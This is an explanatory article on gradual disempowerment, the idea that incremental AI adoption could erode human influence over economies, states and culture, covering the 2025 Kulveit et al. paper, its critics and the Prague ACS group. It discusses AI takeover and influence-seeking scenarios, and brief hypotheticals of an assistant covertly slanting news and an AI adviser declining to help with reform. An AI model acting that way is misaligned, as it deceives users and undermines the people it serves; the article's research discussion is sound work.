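# Gradual disempowerment as a research field: the groups, workshops and funding since 2025

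## What gradual disempowerment means and where the idea came from

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's main systems, such as economies, states and cultures, through many small steps of AI adoption rather than a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud made the argument under that name in a January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. Through six linked claims, they develop the worry that machines will out-compete people in almost every role, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship, and that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them. A shorter *Position* paper followed the same year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Parts of the idea go back to at least 2019.

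### Basic terms

AI alignment, in the narrow sense, means making AI systems faithfully follow the goals of the people who operate them. Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that humanity could lose control of its future even if engineers solved that problem. The operators are largely competing companies and governments, and an aligned system will help a firm cut its workforce if that is the firm's goal.

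Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses them.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines existential risk as the potential for outcomes that would end humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. Gradual disempowerment counts as an existential risk under the second part of that definition, because people could survive, and live comfortably for a long time, after permanently losing any say in what happens next. Some people use the popular word "doom" to mean literal extinction and others use it for something broader, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which adds that no scientific method exists for working out the odds. Duvenaud, relying on personal judgement rather than a data set, puts the probability of doom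 by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, defining doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values.

A structural risk arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, not from a single accident or malicious user. Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk, and proponents of the idea also consider it existential.

### An everyday example

In a hypothetical example, a town housing office buys an AI agent to draft decisions on applications, which officers must sign. In the first year, they read each file and often overrule the agent. But the agent is fast, so the council gives the office more cases and fewer staff, and the officers begin to skim. Some years later, most of them have never decided a case from scratch. When a councillor asks the office to treat carers more generously, no officer can explain how the agent currently weighs caring duties, or tell whether the next version does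 what the councillor wanted. Nobody seized power, each step saved time or money, and officers still sign every decision, but the people of the town have less influence over who gets a home than before.

The office is invented, but the loss of skill in it is a recognised problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems degrades the abilities a human overseer needs, so keeping a "human in the loop" becomes a weaker safeguard the longer people rely on these systems. They think developers could counteract this with better design. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar pattern in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, which Collins (2026) includes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. She argued that operators who handle only the exceptions get too little practice to handle them well. These papers support the story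 at the scale of an office. It is much more contested whether such losses add up across a civilisation and whether anyone could reverse them.

### Takeover, power grabs and the intelligence curse

In the usual account of an AI takeover, a very capable system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. Resources and its own survival help with almost any goal, so it removes the people in its way. Kasirzadeh retells the best-known version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's superintelligence with the single goal of making paperclips, which might eliminate humans to keep them from switching it off. Gradual disempowerment does not require such a system. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), Krueger distinguishes the two routes, writing that humanity could lose all power and go extinct quickly, through a "rogue AI" event,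 or more gradually. Krueger believes that an outcome of this kind could be more likely than not.

In a deliberate power grab, the culprits are human. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours lists the report as further reading in *AI-enabled power grabs*. The remedies target plotters and their tools. For example, military AI systems could have built-in principles against attacking civilians and require several independent authorisations before any extreme action. Such rules would not help in the housing office, because nobody there is plotting to seize power.

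The intelligence curse is more closely related to gradual disempowerment. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine described it in 2025, and Collins summarizes it as the claim that if states and companies don't need people, they won't care about them. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms has less reason to pay for schools or make concessions to strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also rely on this incentive, but the intelligence curse mainly concerns how those in power treat everyone else. Gradual disempowerment also covers the possibility that ministers and company directors lose control of the institutions they nominally run, and it includes culture as well as money and policy.

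Real cases may be hard to classify. In an interview with Hadshar, the 80,000 Hours presenter Zershaaneh Qureshi described a future in which the executives of one AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world, after an "intelligence explosion" (a burst of very rapid AI progress) puts their systems far ahead of all others. If the executives planned this, it is a power grab. If their AI has goals of its own and they are figureheads, it is a takeover. If the government let it happen because the company's taxes had replaced those of workers, who then had little bargaining power, it is the intelligence curse. If agencies, banks and newspapers each handed one more function to the company's models because their rivals had already done so, gradual disempowerment is the better description, and the executives are the last people whose decisions still matter. The description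 can also change over time, since what looks like a slow erosion of checks and balances early on may look like a power grab by the end.

Nobody knows how much each of these routes contributes. When Hadshar announced the 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration* (2025), which Hadshar wrote, the

announcement listed the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse among the things researchers should understand better. This matters because people often work on measures that help against only one of the three. That may be fine if all three are similarly important, or a poor use of a small workforce if one dominates. Hadshar suggests that transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, would help with all three.

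### Precursors, 2019 to 2024

The vocabulary of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to dividing AI risks into misuse, where someone uses the technology unethically, and accidents, where it behaves in unintended ways, because both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, but on one reading, which historians still debate, they helped cause the war.

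Zwetsloot and Dafoe also reinterpreted a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. This suggests testing whether a risk is structural by asking if the danger would fall were one person or firm to behave differently. If the danger would stay about the same, the risk is structural, and it makes more sense to ask what made the conditions so dangerous than what triggered the accident.

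The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling a problem "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to find somebody to take charge of the problem.

Also in 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* how a slow loss of control might unfold. He distinguished goals that people can measure quickly from those they can't. Trial and error works well on the first kind, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. Police could then lower reported crimes without preventing crime, and investors could own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money affects the world. For a while people would notice and fix each bad measure,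 until fixing them became too hard for human reasoning. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In this scenario, people do get richer for a time, states that slow down fall behind, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

A second scenario in the same post, "going out with a bang", is closer to a takeover. In it, AI systems that seek influence for themselves fail together during a crisis, and people cannot recover. Christiano presented both scenarios as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if AI systems do not try to do what their operators want. Duvenaud's later claim does not depend on that condition, which is probably the largest difference between the 2019 post and the 2025 paper.

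Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified risks by accountability, asking whose actions lead to a harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. The first of their six types is "diffusion of responsibility", in which nobody in particular is primarily responsible. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

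Their fictional example, the "production web", is slower. Competing firms sell software that helps managers, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that insist on human staff cannot match the prices of automated ones. Automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing prefer to deal with one another because human-run partners are slow, and in time they need no input from outside the group. Meanwhile, quality of life improves in almost every country. Board members later find that they cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, but by then people depend on those companies for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run short.

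The flash crash gives this story limited support. It shows that algorithms from many firms can together cause harm that none of the firms intended. But it was over in minutes and people reversed the damage, so it offers no evidence about slow or permanent harm.

Kasirzadeh challenged the assumption, explicit in the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, that an existential catastrophe must be a single event. She contrasted this "decisive" picture with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's scenario, set around 2040, manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecure systems have already weakened trust and markets when a cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that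 their complexity is a reason to monitor for thresholds and early warning signs, but does not specify where the thresholds lie. The accumulative picture still ends with a trigger and a collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment requires neither and could reach its end point in a society that is still calm and rich.

### A poor fit for existing research teams

Critch and Russell observed in 2023 that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risk had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system. There are good reasons for this focus, since a team can get an answer when it tests one model for deception, inspects one developer's security, or checks whether a tool would help someone build a weapon. In the production web, however, all of those teams could find no problems, because the software does what managers ask and no criminal is involved. The harm comes from the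 pattern of trade among the companies, and *TASRA* warns that no individual company might be responsible for preventing such a harm, or even capable of noticing it. One conscientious company would not change much, because its competitors would undercut it if it kept its human managers.

The available expertise was also wrong for the task. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in 2019 that people who worked on misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology for lessons, while those who worked on accidents looked to machine-learning engineers. With some exceptions, social scientists and historians had been slow to pay attention to AI, though many of them study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. Critch and Russell thought that oversight of this kind would probably need a new discipline combining control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

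Kasirzadeh calls the result "the risk fragmentation problem". Specialists in social and ethical harms use different terms and methods from specialists in catastrophic risk, and risks that fall between the two fields can build up unnoticed. Regulation tends to be divided in a similar way. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories, and AI companies' safety frameworks cover what each company can do internally about its own risks. Neither approach has an obvious place for a danger that arises from many deployments combined, each acceptable by itself.

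In October 2026 the idea reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose headline added that this scenario "may be the hardest to stop". In it, one researcher called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A problem of that size affects every institution, and each can reasonably regard it as the responsibility of another. To own a problem, an institution needs a mandate to deal with it, a way to tell whether it is getting worse, the means to act, and someone to answer to. It is an open question whether any institution owns gradual disempowerment in this sense, or could.

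## The argument of the 2025 paper and the objections to it

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned" to societal systems as well as to AI. An aligned economy, state or culture tends to produce what people want. Their 2025 paper makes six claims about how such systems stay aligned and how AI could change that.

### The six claims

1. Societal systems are fairly aligned with human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way. Long-run gains in health, literacy and income support this claim. It would be false if institutions already ignored most people and living standards had risen for unrelated reasons.

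2. People keep the systems aligned in two ways. Explicit control is deliberate steering, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it needs their work and cooperation. Strikes are evidence of implicit alignment, since they succeed only when someone needs the strikers. If laws and elections could protect people equally well without that need, implicit alignment would matter little.

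3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken. The closest evidence comes from states that live on oil instead of taxes. A country that automated most of its work while its citizens kept as much say as before would be a counterexample.

4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. Social media feeds that hold users' attention at the expense of their sleep are a small-scale case. The claim fails if AI helps people repair bad incentives at least as much as it helps others exploit them.

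5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely. Lobbying shows how money turns into policy. But states also break up monopolies, and newspapers expose corrupt ministers. If such corrections usually won, the claim would be wrong.

6. If several systems drift away from human preferences together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and this would be an existential catastrophe. Nobody has observed such an outcome, so the support is indirect. The drift might instead stop at a level that people can tolerate, or some group of people might stay in charge throughout.

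The conclusion is that incremental AI progress could permanently disempower humanity.

The third claim describes only what follows if the systems need people less. The conclusion also requires AI to replace most human work and judgement in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition will probably bring this about, and that AI differs from earlier machines, which took over some tasks and left people free to move to others. An AI that can learn nearly any cognitive task could compete for the new jobs as well. If a large class of essential work stayed human, for technical or legal reasons, the argument would be much weaker.

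The ICML version, *Position*, is eleven pages long and a little bolder in its wording, though its abstract follows the same steps. The January subtitle was "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", and the conference title states that humanity faces such a risk. The conference abstract also refers to "existing misalignments" that AI may amplify, a possibility the January abstract raised only conditionally, "to the extent that" systems reward the wrong outcomes.

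### Influence over the economy, the state and culture

In the economy, people exercise explicit control when they choose products, join boycotts, bargain through unions or vote for regulation. Implicit alignment works without anyone intending it. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they compete for what workers spend by making things that workers want.

Automation interrupts this circle at the first step. Competition pushes firms to replace their staff, as in the production web in *TASRA*. As wages shrink relative to the whole economy, so does household spending. Other firms become better customers, and production shifts towards what they need, such as chips, electricity or data. Consumer choice also weakens, because consumers influence production in proportion to the money they have. People therefore lose explicit control and implicit alignment through the same process, which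 is the main reason *Gradual Disempowerment* gives for not expecting one to compensate for the other.

States offer people elections, courts and the right to protest. They also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and officials, which gives ordinary people some informal power to block what a government does. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak a plan or carry it out slowly. A government that can collect revenue, process cases and keep order with AI does not have to worry about such resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the result of the paper's political scenario as an AI-run bureaucracy that is effective but lacks democratic participation.

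The idea that people could lose control of culture is less familiar. People steer culture explicitly when they decide what to teach, publish or criticise. They also steer it implicitly, because ideas have always needed human minds to carry them. An idea that badly harms its followers tends to run out of followers. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have dwindled to a handful of members. If AI systems write much of what people read, and also read and pass on one another's work, ideas can spread without benefiting any human.

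Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, praises its argument about cultural evolution. Davidson describes past cultural evolution as confined to the parts of "culture space" that keep humans economically productive, and therefore alive. Once AI makes human labour obsolete, this constraint no longer applies. The argument does not depend on any AI wanting to manipulate people, although AI companions and persuasive media could add to the problem by exploiting people's weaknesses.

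### How a loss in one system spreads

Suppose a few highly automated freight companies become very profitable. They can afford better lobbyists than the remaining human-run companies, and they persuade a transport ministry to drop a rule that a person must approve large contracts. This makes automated trade even cheaper. The companies also advertise, sponsor research and fund news outlets, and in time many voters come to see human approval as an outdated obstacle. A politician who wants to restore the rule then faces well-funded opponents and an indifferent public.

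At each stage of this hypothetical case, people's loss of influence over one system also weakens their influence over another. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes these effects as mutually reinforcing, because economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people vote and spend.

Societies have usually used one system to repair another. When factory owners had too much power over their workers, the workers used votes and newspapers to get labour laws passed. This requires at least one system that still responds to people. If the same technology causes the economy, the state and culture all to drift, there may be no such system left, which is why the risk of systems failing together is so important to the sixth claim.

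### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people's share of resources and influence falls, though their standard of living may stay the same or improve. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the ability to secure their own basic needs or to make decisions about their own lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, which may be fed but have no control over their lives.

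Arithmetic shows how the first condition can lead to the second. If people direct 90% of an economy of size 100, they direct resources worth 90. If the economy grows to 1,000 while their share falls to 20%, they direct 200. They are more than twice as rich, and few of them may see a reason to object. If the economy then grows to 5,000 and their share falls to 1%, they direct 50, less than they started with. People get poorer whenever their share shrinks by a larger factor than the economy grows.

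Land is a harder case because nobody can make much more of it. If people's share of the land falls from 90% to 20%, they have less land, however fast everything else grows. Energy and clean water could also be in limited supply for a time. An automated firm that earns more from a field than a farmer does can outbid the farmer for it, so food could become expensive even in an otherwise extremely productive economy.

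Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the paper with its authors in public comments, doubts that people would starve for this reason. He estimated that feeding everyone now costs about 1% of world GDP and expected that share to fall as AI made the economy larger. Another participant replied that living as comfortably as today would take closer to 100% of today's GDP, and that competition happens between companies, not at the level of a civilisation. A company that employed one person at $5,000 a month and automated everything else would lose investors to a fully automated one.

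Greenblatt's figure is a good reason to doubt that scarcity alone would kill anyone, but it gives little indication of who would pay. Even if the cost is small, somebody who controls the money has to want to spend it on people. Whether relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment therefore depends largely on whether some people keep real control, which several of the objections below address.

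### A state that stops living on wages

A hypothetical state gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, 5% from taxes on AI companies' profits and 35% from other sources. Twenty years later, wages provide 10% and AI profits 55%. At both times, the finance ministry considers two programmes that each cost 2% of revenue. One trains adults and would raise all wages by 5%. The other subsidises electricity for data centres and would raise AI profits by 5%. For simplicity, tax receipts rise in proportion to wages and profits.

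| | At the start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue gained from training | 3% | 0.5% |
| Net result after the 2% cost | +1% | −1.5% |
| Revenue gained from cheap electricity | 0.25% | 2.75% |
| Net result after the 2% cost | −1.75% | +0.75% |

At the start, training pays for itself and the electricity subsidy loses money. Twenty years later, the subsidy pays for itself and training loses money, even if the ministry's officials care about citizens as much as before. Bargaining power also shifts from workers to AI companies. A month-long strike that stops half of all wages costs the state 2.5% of its annual revenue at the start and about 0.4% later, not counting its effect on profits. If companies that earn a fifth of AI profits threaten to move abroad, they put 1% of revenue at risk at the start and 11% later.

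Voters could still demand the training programme. The state may well be richer, and it could pay for training out of AI profits because people want it, much as Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. The illustration therefore shows implicit alignment weakening while explicit control stays in place, whereas the third claim requires both to weaken.

Kulveit and colleagues look for evidence of this in rentier states, which live mainly on income from natural resources. As in the intelligence curse, rulers of these states have little incentive to bargain with citizens, and they can spend resource income on favours for supporters and on the police. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001, from data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over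 much longer periods and found in 2011 that resource income did not generally lead to dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

This evidence supports the paper's argument only in part. It fits the view that resource income helps whoever is already in power to stay there, which would be worrying for people in autocracies and fairly reassuring for people in old democracies. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, while a state with capable AI might not, so the danger from AI could be greater than the evidence from rentier states suggests. But a government usually controls the oil under its territory, whereas AI profits belong to companies that it has to tax, so it might end up depending on a few large taxpayers rather than on nobody.

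### Would aligned AI advisers warn people?

Greenblatt's main objection is that the paper underestimates what good AI advice could do. If engineers solved alignment in the narrow sense at little extra cost, Greenblatt argues, people could ask AI systems where a given way of running a company or a government would lead. They would choose another way if the answer were total human disempowerment. Shareholders, directors and ministers want to keep their own power, so self-interest might be enough to prevent that outcome even if they coordinated badly.

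People could also have AI representatives that invest and negotiate for them as hard as any rival system, and then let their owners decide what to do with the proceeds. If so, explicit control could survive the loss of implicit alignment, and the third claim would be false. Greenblatt still expects that power might be extremely unequal, and finds it plausible that conflict during a very fast transition could kill more than half of humanity, but those would be different dangers from the one in the paper.

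Duvenaud acknowledged in the same exchange that this was an obvious objection and that the paper had not directly addressed it. Duvenaud conceded that solving alignment with individual users might be enough, but said this depends on how hard it is for competitors to agree to hold back. If coordination is too hard, people could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

Kulveit replied that individuals already direct institutions less than the objection assumes. Organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Chief executives and prime ministers get money and status from the institutions they lead, and in return they largely do what keeps those institutions going. Kulveit also asked who would request the advice, and imagined an AI adviser that confirms the danger and explains that the government needs massive reform, but declines to help because that could destabilise the state,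 and offers mental health advice instead.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised the related difficulty that an AI doesn't make unwise people wise by satisfying their preferences. If half of a government's officials ask an AI how to legalise a useful medical test during a pandemic, and the other half ask how to follow the existing rules and avoid embarrassment, each official may get excellent help and the test may still be illegal.

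Krueger concentrated on competition and proposed a simple model in which two teams of people and AI systems compete for power. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its humans stay in charge. Krueger predicted that Team A would win, but that its humans would no longer be in power. A company that waits days for its managers to discuss a decision would be at a similar disadvantage if a competitor could simulate the whole meeting in seconds.

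Greenblatt answered that B's AI could seek power in the same way as A's, keep its humans alive using few resources, and later defer to them about how to use what it had gained, so B would lose very little. If alignment is not yet solved, B does have to spend time on it. In Greenblatt's example, B's lead over A is equally likely to be anywhere from minus three to plus three months. If B delays by one month for safety work, it needs a lead of more than one month to finish first, which gives it a one-in-three chance. If the safety work has a 50% chance of success, B wins with its humans in control in one case out of six, compared with one out of two if it had nothing to solve. Greenblatt considered this a serious danger from misaligned AI, but not gradual disempowerment.

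Much of the disagreement depends on whether staying in control reduces an actor's resources once or every year. An actor that loses 2% once keeps 98% of what it would otherwise have had. If it loses 2% every year, it has about 36% after fifty years. Nobody in the exchange had data on this. Greenblatt's argument seems strong against a story in which powerful people give up control without noticing, because good advice can correct that mistake. It is weaker against one in which they notice but each still finds that they would lose too much by stopping alone, because advice doesn't change what competitors do.

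In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than the 2025 paper. He treats disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment to users, because people would voluntarily hand AI systems more and more power, and he doubts that humans would survive this for long. But Mowshowitz does not answer Greenblatt's question about why those with the most to lose would go along with it.

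### Would some people stay in charge?

Another critic in the comments, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, accepted that society's alignment probably relies on human labour and cognition, but doubted that all humans would lose control. Companies today serve their owners reasonably well, Roger argued, so fully automated companies would presumably make their shareholders very rich. Those shareholders, a dictator or some corrupt politicians would then decide what the economy produces. Roger asked how all of them would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy served AI. Roger wanted one concrete story in which every step is plausible and no human ends up in control.

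Roger also listed conditions that would make such a story unlikely, including no global war and no strong legal rights for AI systems. One of the paper's authors largely agreed that these conditions matter, but could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of them completely failed. The author expected the condition about AI rights to be the most important and the first to fail. If AI systems could own property, people would no longer be the final owners of everything that AI produces.

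The same author admitted that the paper had not explained how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover, and said that one reason for working on it is that it makes a takeover more likely. Davidson similarly writes in his notes that the paper is useful for understanding how structural and competitive pressures contribute to misalignment and to concentrated power. On this reading, gradual disempowerment is mainly a set of pressures that make other catastrophes more likely. The sixth claim would then need to say that *most people* lose their influence, which is easier to defend than the claim that everyone does. That outcome would still be a disaster for most people, but some of the remedies would be more like those against power grabs.

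In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but says he is far from convinced. He is more optimistic about ownership, pointing out that people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek for very small sums. He asks why the future should not be decentralised, with many checks and balances and plenty of human ownership.

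Cheap models make it harder for one company or small group to control everyone else. They are less helpful against competition, since the production web arises because many firms compete. Ownership also protects people only while owners can tell what their companies are doing and overrule them. Roger disagreed with the paper about how well shareholders can do this even now, and evidence on that point would strengthen the argument.

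### Were societal systems ever well aligned?

Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* develops this objection to the first claim. Its author, who is relatively new to AI safety, argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume a healthy starting point without showing that one exists. People's ability to understand their situation, and institutions' ability to correct mistakes, may have declined before AI arrived. If so, dependence on AI would take hold faster and be harder to reverse.

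The essay draws its evidence from American education, media and government. It describes how a change in federal law weakened the testing system that had identified failing schools. The share of US adults in the lowest literacy band, level 1 or below, rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. In 1987, regulators repealed a rule requiring balanced media coverage, and a few conglomerates later bought much of the industry. On government, the essay relies on a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who analysed 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002 and found that majorities generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests.

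Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this in a footnote denying that existing systems are just or completely satisfy human preferences. Their argument requires only that these systems have some degree of alignment that AI could remove. The essay treats this as a retreat from "fairly aligned" and is right that the difference matters. A slightly aligned system may have too little capacity for self-correction to support any plan that relies on governments noticing the problem and acting in time.

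The finding about majorities damages the paper less than it seems to, because wealthy and ordinary Americans often want the same policies. The public therefore frequently gets its way even where its opinion has little independent effect. This resembles implicit alignment, in which a system serves people without their steering it. It also makes the third claim more worrying, because this overlap of interests could end when the wealthy no longer need healthy workers or paying customers. The essay's other evidence is harder to interpret, because it shows declines in one country over a few decades and does not establish that institutions have stopped serving people overall.

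Krueger shares much of this pessimism. He told Greenblatt that corruption, coercion and coordination failures are already rampant and that AI will probably make them worse. Greenblatt replied that those failures mostly move resources from some people to others. Krueger disagreed, arguing that bureaucracies and crude automated decision systems already hold power over people.

### Would people fight back?

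Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the causal mechanisms in both the paper and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario are mostly technical and economic, and that all their feedback loops make matters worse. In both, people appear as onlookers who never organise, strike or change their minds on a large scale. This challenges the fifth claim, since resistance in one system could slow the losses in another.

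Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI and demanded protective rules. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time because many of the workers AI displaces are skilled professionals who know how to organise. Others will depend on AI companies for their living, and a bloc of "AI-loyalists" might confront one of "anti-AI radicals".

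Countries also differ. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over deployment. Jedlička therefore expects several futures to unfold at different speeds, instead of the "global and permanent" disempowerment that the paper warns of. Fear of advanced AI could also change how the technology develops before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological one.

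The objection succeeds against any version of the argument in which people passively accept each step, but it does less to show that people who resist would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and governments that suppress unrest can come out of it stronger. Strikes and revolts also work best while employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. If the third claim is right, people who resist early have much more leverage than people who wait, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain a late revolt. Differences between countries can both help and hurt, because a cautious country may preserve human influence at home but still come under pressure from less cautious rivals.

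Jedlička does not specify when resistance would outweigh competition, and allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden upheaval. Jedlička's argument leaves open how likely disempowerment is, but makes a smooth, uncontested decline look less likely.

### Which claims could evidence settle?

The first claim is partly empirical and partly conceptual. Researchers can measure how often policy follows public opinion or how income affects health, but first they must decide how much alignment counts as "fairly aligned" and whose preferences to include. The division into explicit control and implicit alignment is conceptual, so data could not refute it, though it may be more or less useful. How much of people's present influence comes from implicit alignment is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because no society has yet run without human labour.

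The paper's most important empirical premise is that people lose influence as systems need them less. Rentier states give a rough test of this, and industries or public agencies that automate at different speeds could give better ones. Researchers could look at whether customers, staff and citizens lose the ability to change decisions, and whether they regain it when they try. The effects of AI on bad incentives and the links between systems can also be studied empirically, although a study that records only harmful feedback would miss the corrections that Jedlička describes. Such evidence would also help researchers judge the paper's proposed remedies, which include measuring and strengthening human influence.

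The sixth claim combines a forecast with a value judgement. Evidence about smaller losses of influence could make the forecast more or less credible, but it would not show that the process would continue to the end or that nobody could reverse it. On the value judgement, one reader asked the authors whether a gradual and peaceful disempowerment of humanity could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. Someone who thinks so could accept every empirical premise in the paper and still deny that the outcome would be a catastrophe.

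## The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) in early June 2022, two and a half years before the group's 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment appeared. They wanted to study how people, institutions and AI systems with different goals affect one another. Their plans did not mention gradual disempowerment, a concept that later grew out of this work.

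### Origins and legal form

Kulveit has a doctorate in physics from Charles University in Prague and worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding ACS, according to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Gavenčiak and Kulveit formed the core of the new group, and Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech were its first collaborators.

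ACS belongs to the university's Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute whose members include statistical physicists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. The founders wanted to have academic critics nearby and to let young researchers join without damaging their academic careers. They also wanted to hire quickly and pay competitive salaries, which is easier outside a university, so they paired the academic group with a non-profit.

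Kulveit and a few collaborators started that non-profit, Epistea, in 2019 to run workshops on clear thinking, but the pandemic halted most of its plans. In 2022 Kulveit and Irena Kotíková turned it into a service organisation led by Kotíková. Epistea's *Announcing a new organization* (2023) lists ACS among the projects Epistea supports and offers such projects help with accounting, visas, event staffing and fiscal sponsorship, which means Epistea can receive and manage money for groups that are not legal entities. The Longterm Wiki names "Epistea, z.s." (the abbreviation marks a registered association under Czech law) as the recipient of a 2025 grant for ACS. The university is therefore ACS's academic host, while Epistea is its legal host for donations.

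### Alignment interfaces

The group's founding announcement starts from the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. For example, a user, a developer, a state and an AI have six such boundaries between them, and something different can go wrong at each.

| Interface | An example of misalignment |
|---|---|
| Developer and AI | The AI does something its developer did not intend |
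| User and AI | The AI gives answers that don't serve the user |
| State and AI | An AI that processes tax returns misapplies the law |
| User and developer | The developer profits from habits the user regrets |
| State and developer | The developer evades regulation |
| User and state | The government ignores its citizens |

Most researchers work on one row and set the others aside. Someone working on the first row, for instance, may assume that once a powerful AI does what its developer wants, the AI will help sort out politics. This approach makes sense if the problems are separate, because a solution to one then holds whatever happens with the others. Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly, or in their term, that the interfaces are "coupled".

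In a hypothetical case of coupling, millions of citizens get their news from a developer's AI assistant. At first the assistant follows instructions unreliably, and when the developer tries to slant its answers, users notice the clumsy result. Researchers then solve the problem in the first row, and the assistant does exactly what the developer asks. The government, which decides whether the developer may build new data centres, asks for friendlier coverage of a tax reform. The developer agrees, and the assistant slants its answers skilfully. Fewer citizens hear the objections to the reform, and fewer complain to their representatives. The improvement between developer and AI has made matters worse between user and AI and between user and state, but a team that tested only whether the assistant obeyed its developer would have recorded a success.

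Coupling can also help. If users would leave for a rival assistant as soon as they suspected a slant, the developer would have a reason to refuse the government. The idea of coupled interfaces implies that studying one row cannot show which effect is stronger, but it does not predict the answer.

A commenter on the announcement rejected the approach, arguing that the interface between AI developers and a single AI is vastly harder and more lethal than all the others, that nobody has a plan for it, and that people turn to softer problems because those look easier to solve. If that is right, the other five interfaces hardly matter, since a failure in the first would kill everyone before the rest could go wrong. But the interfaces could still be coupled even if one is far more dangerous than the rest. The objection is also weaker if many AI systems develop over years and none is strong enough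 to take over, which is the scenario ACS set out to study.

The announcement outlined three projects. In one, the founders assumed a future with ecosystems of AI services and asked whether patterns could emerge among the many systems and begin to behave as if they had goals of their own. They compared these to the influence-seeking patterns in Christiano's 2019 post.

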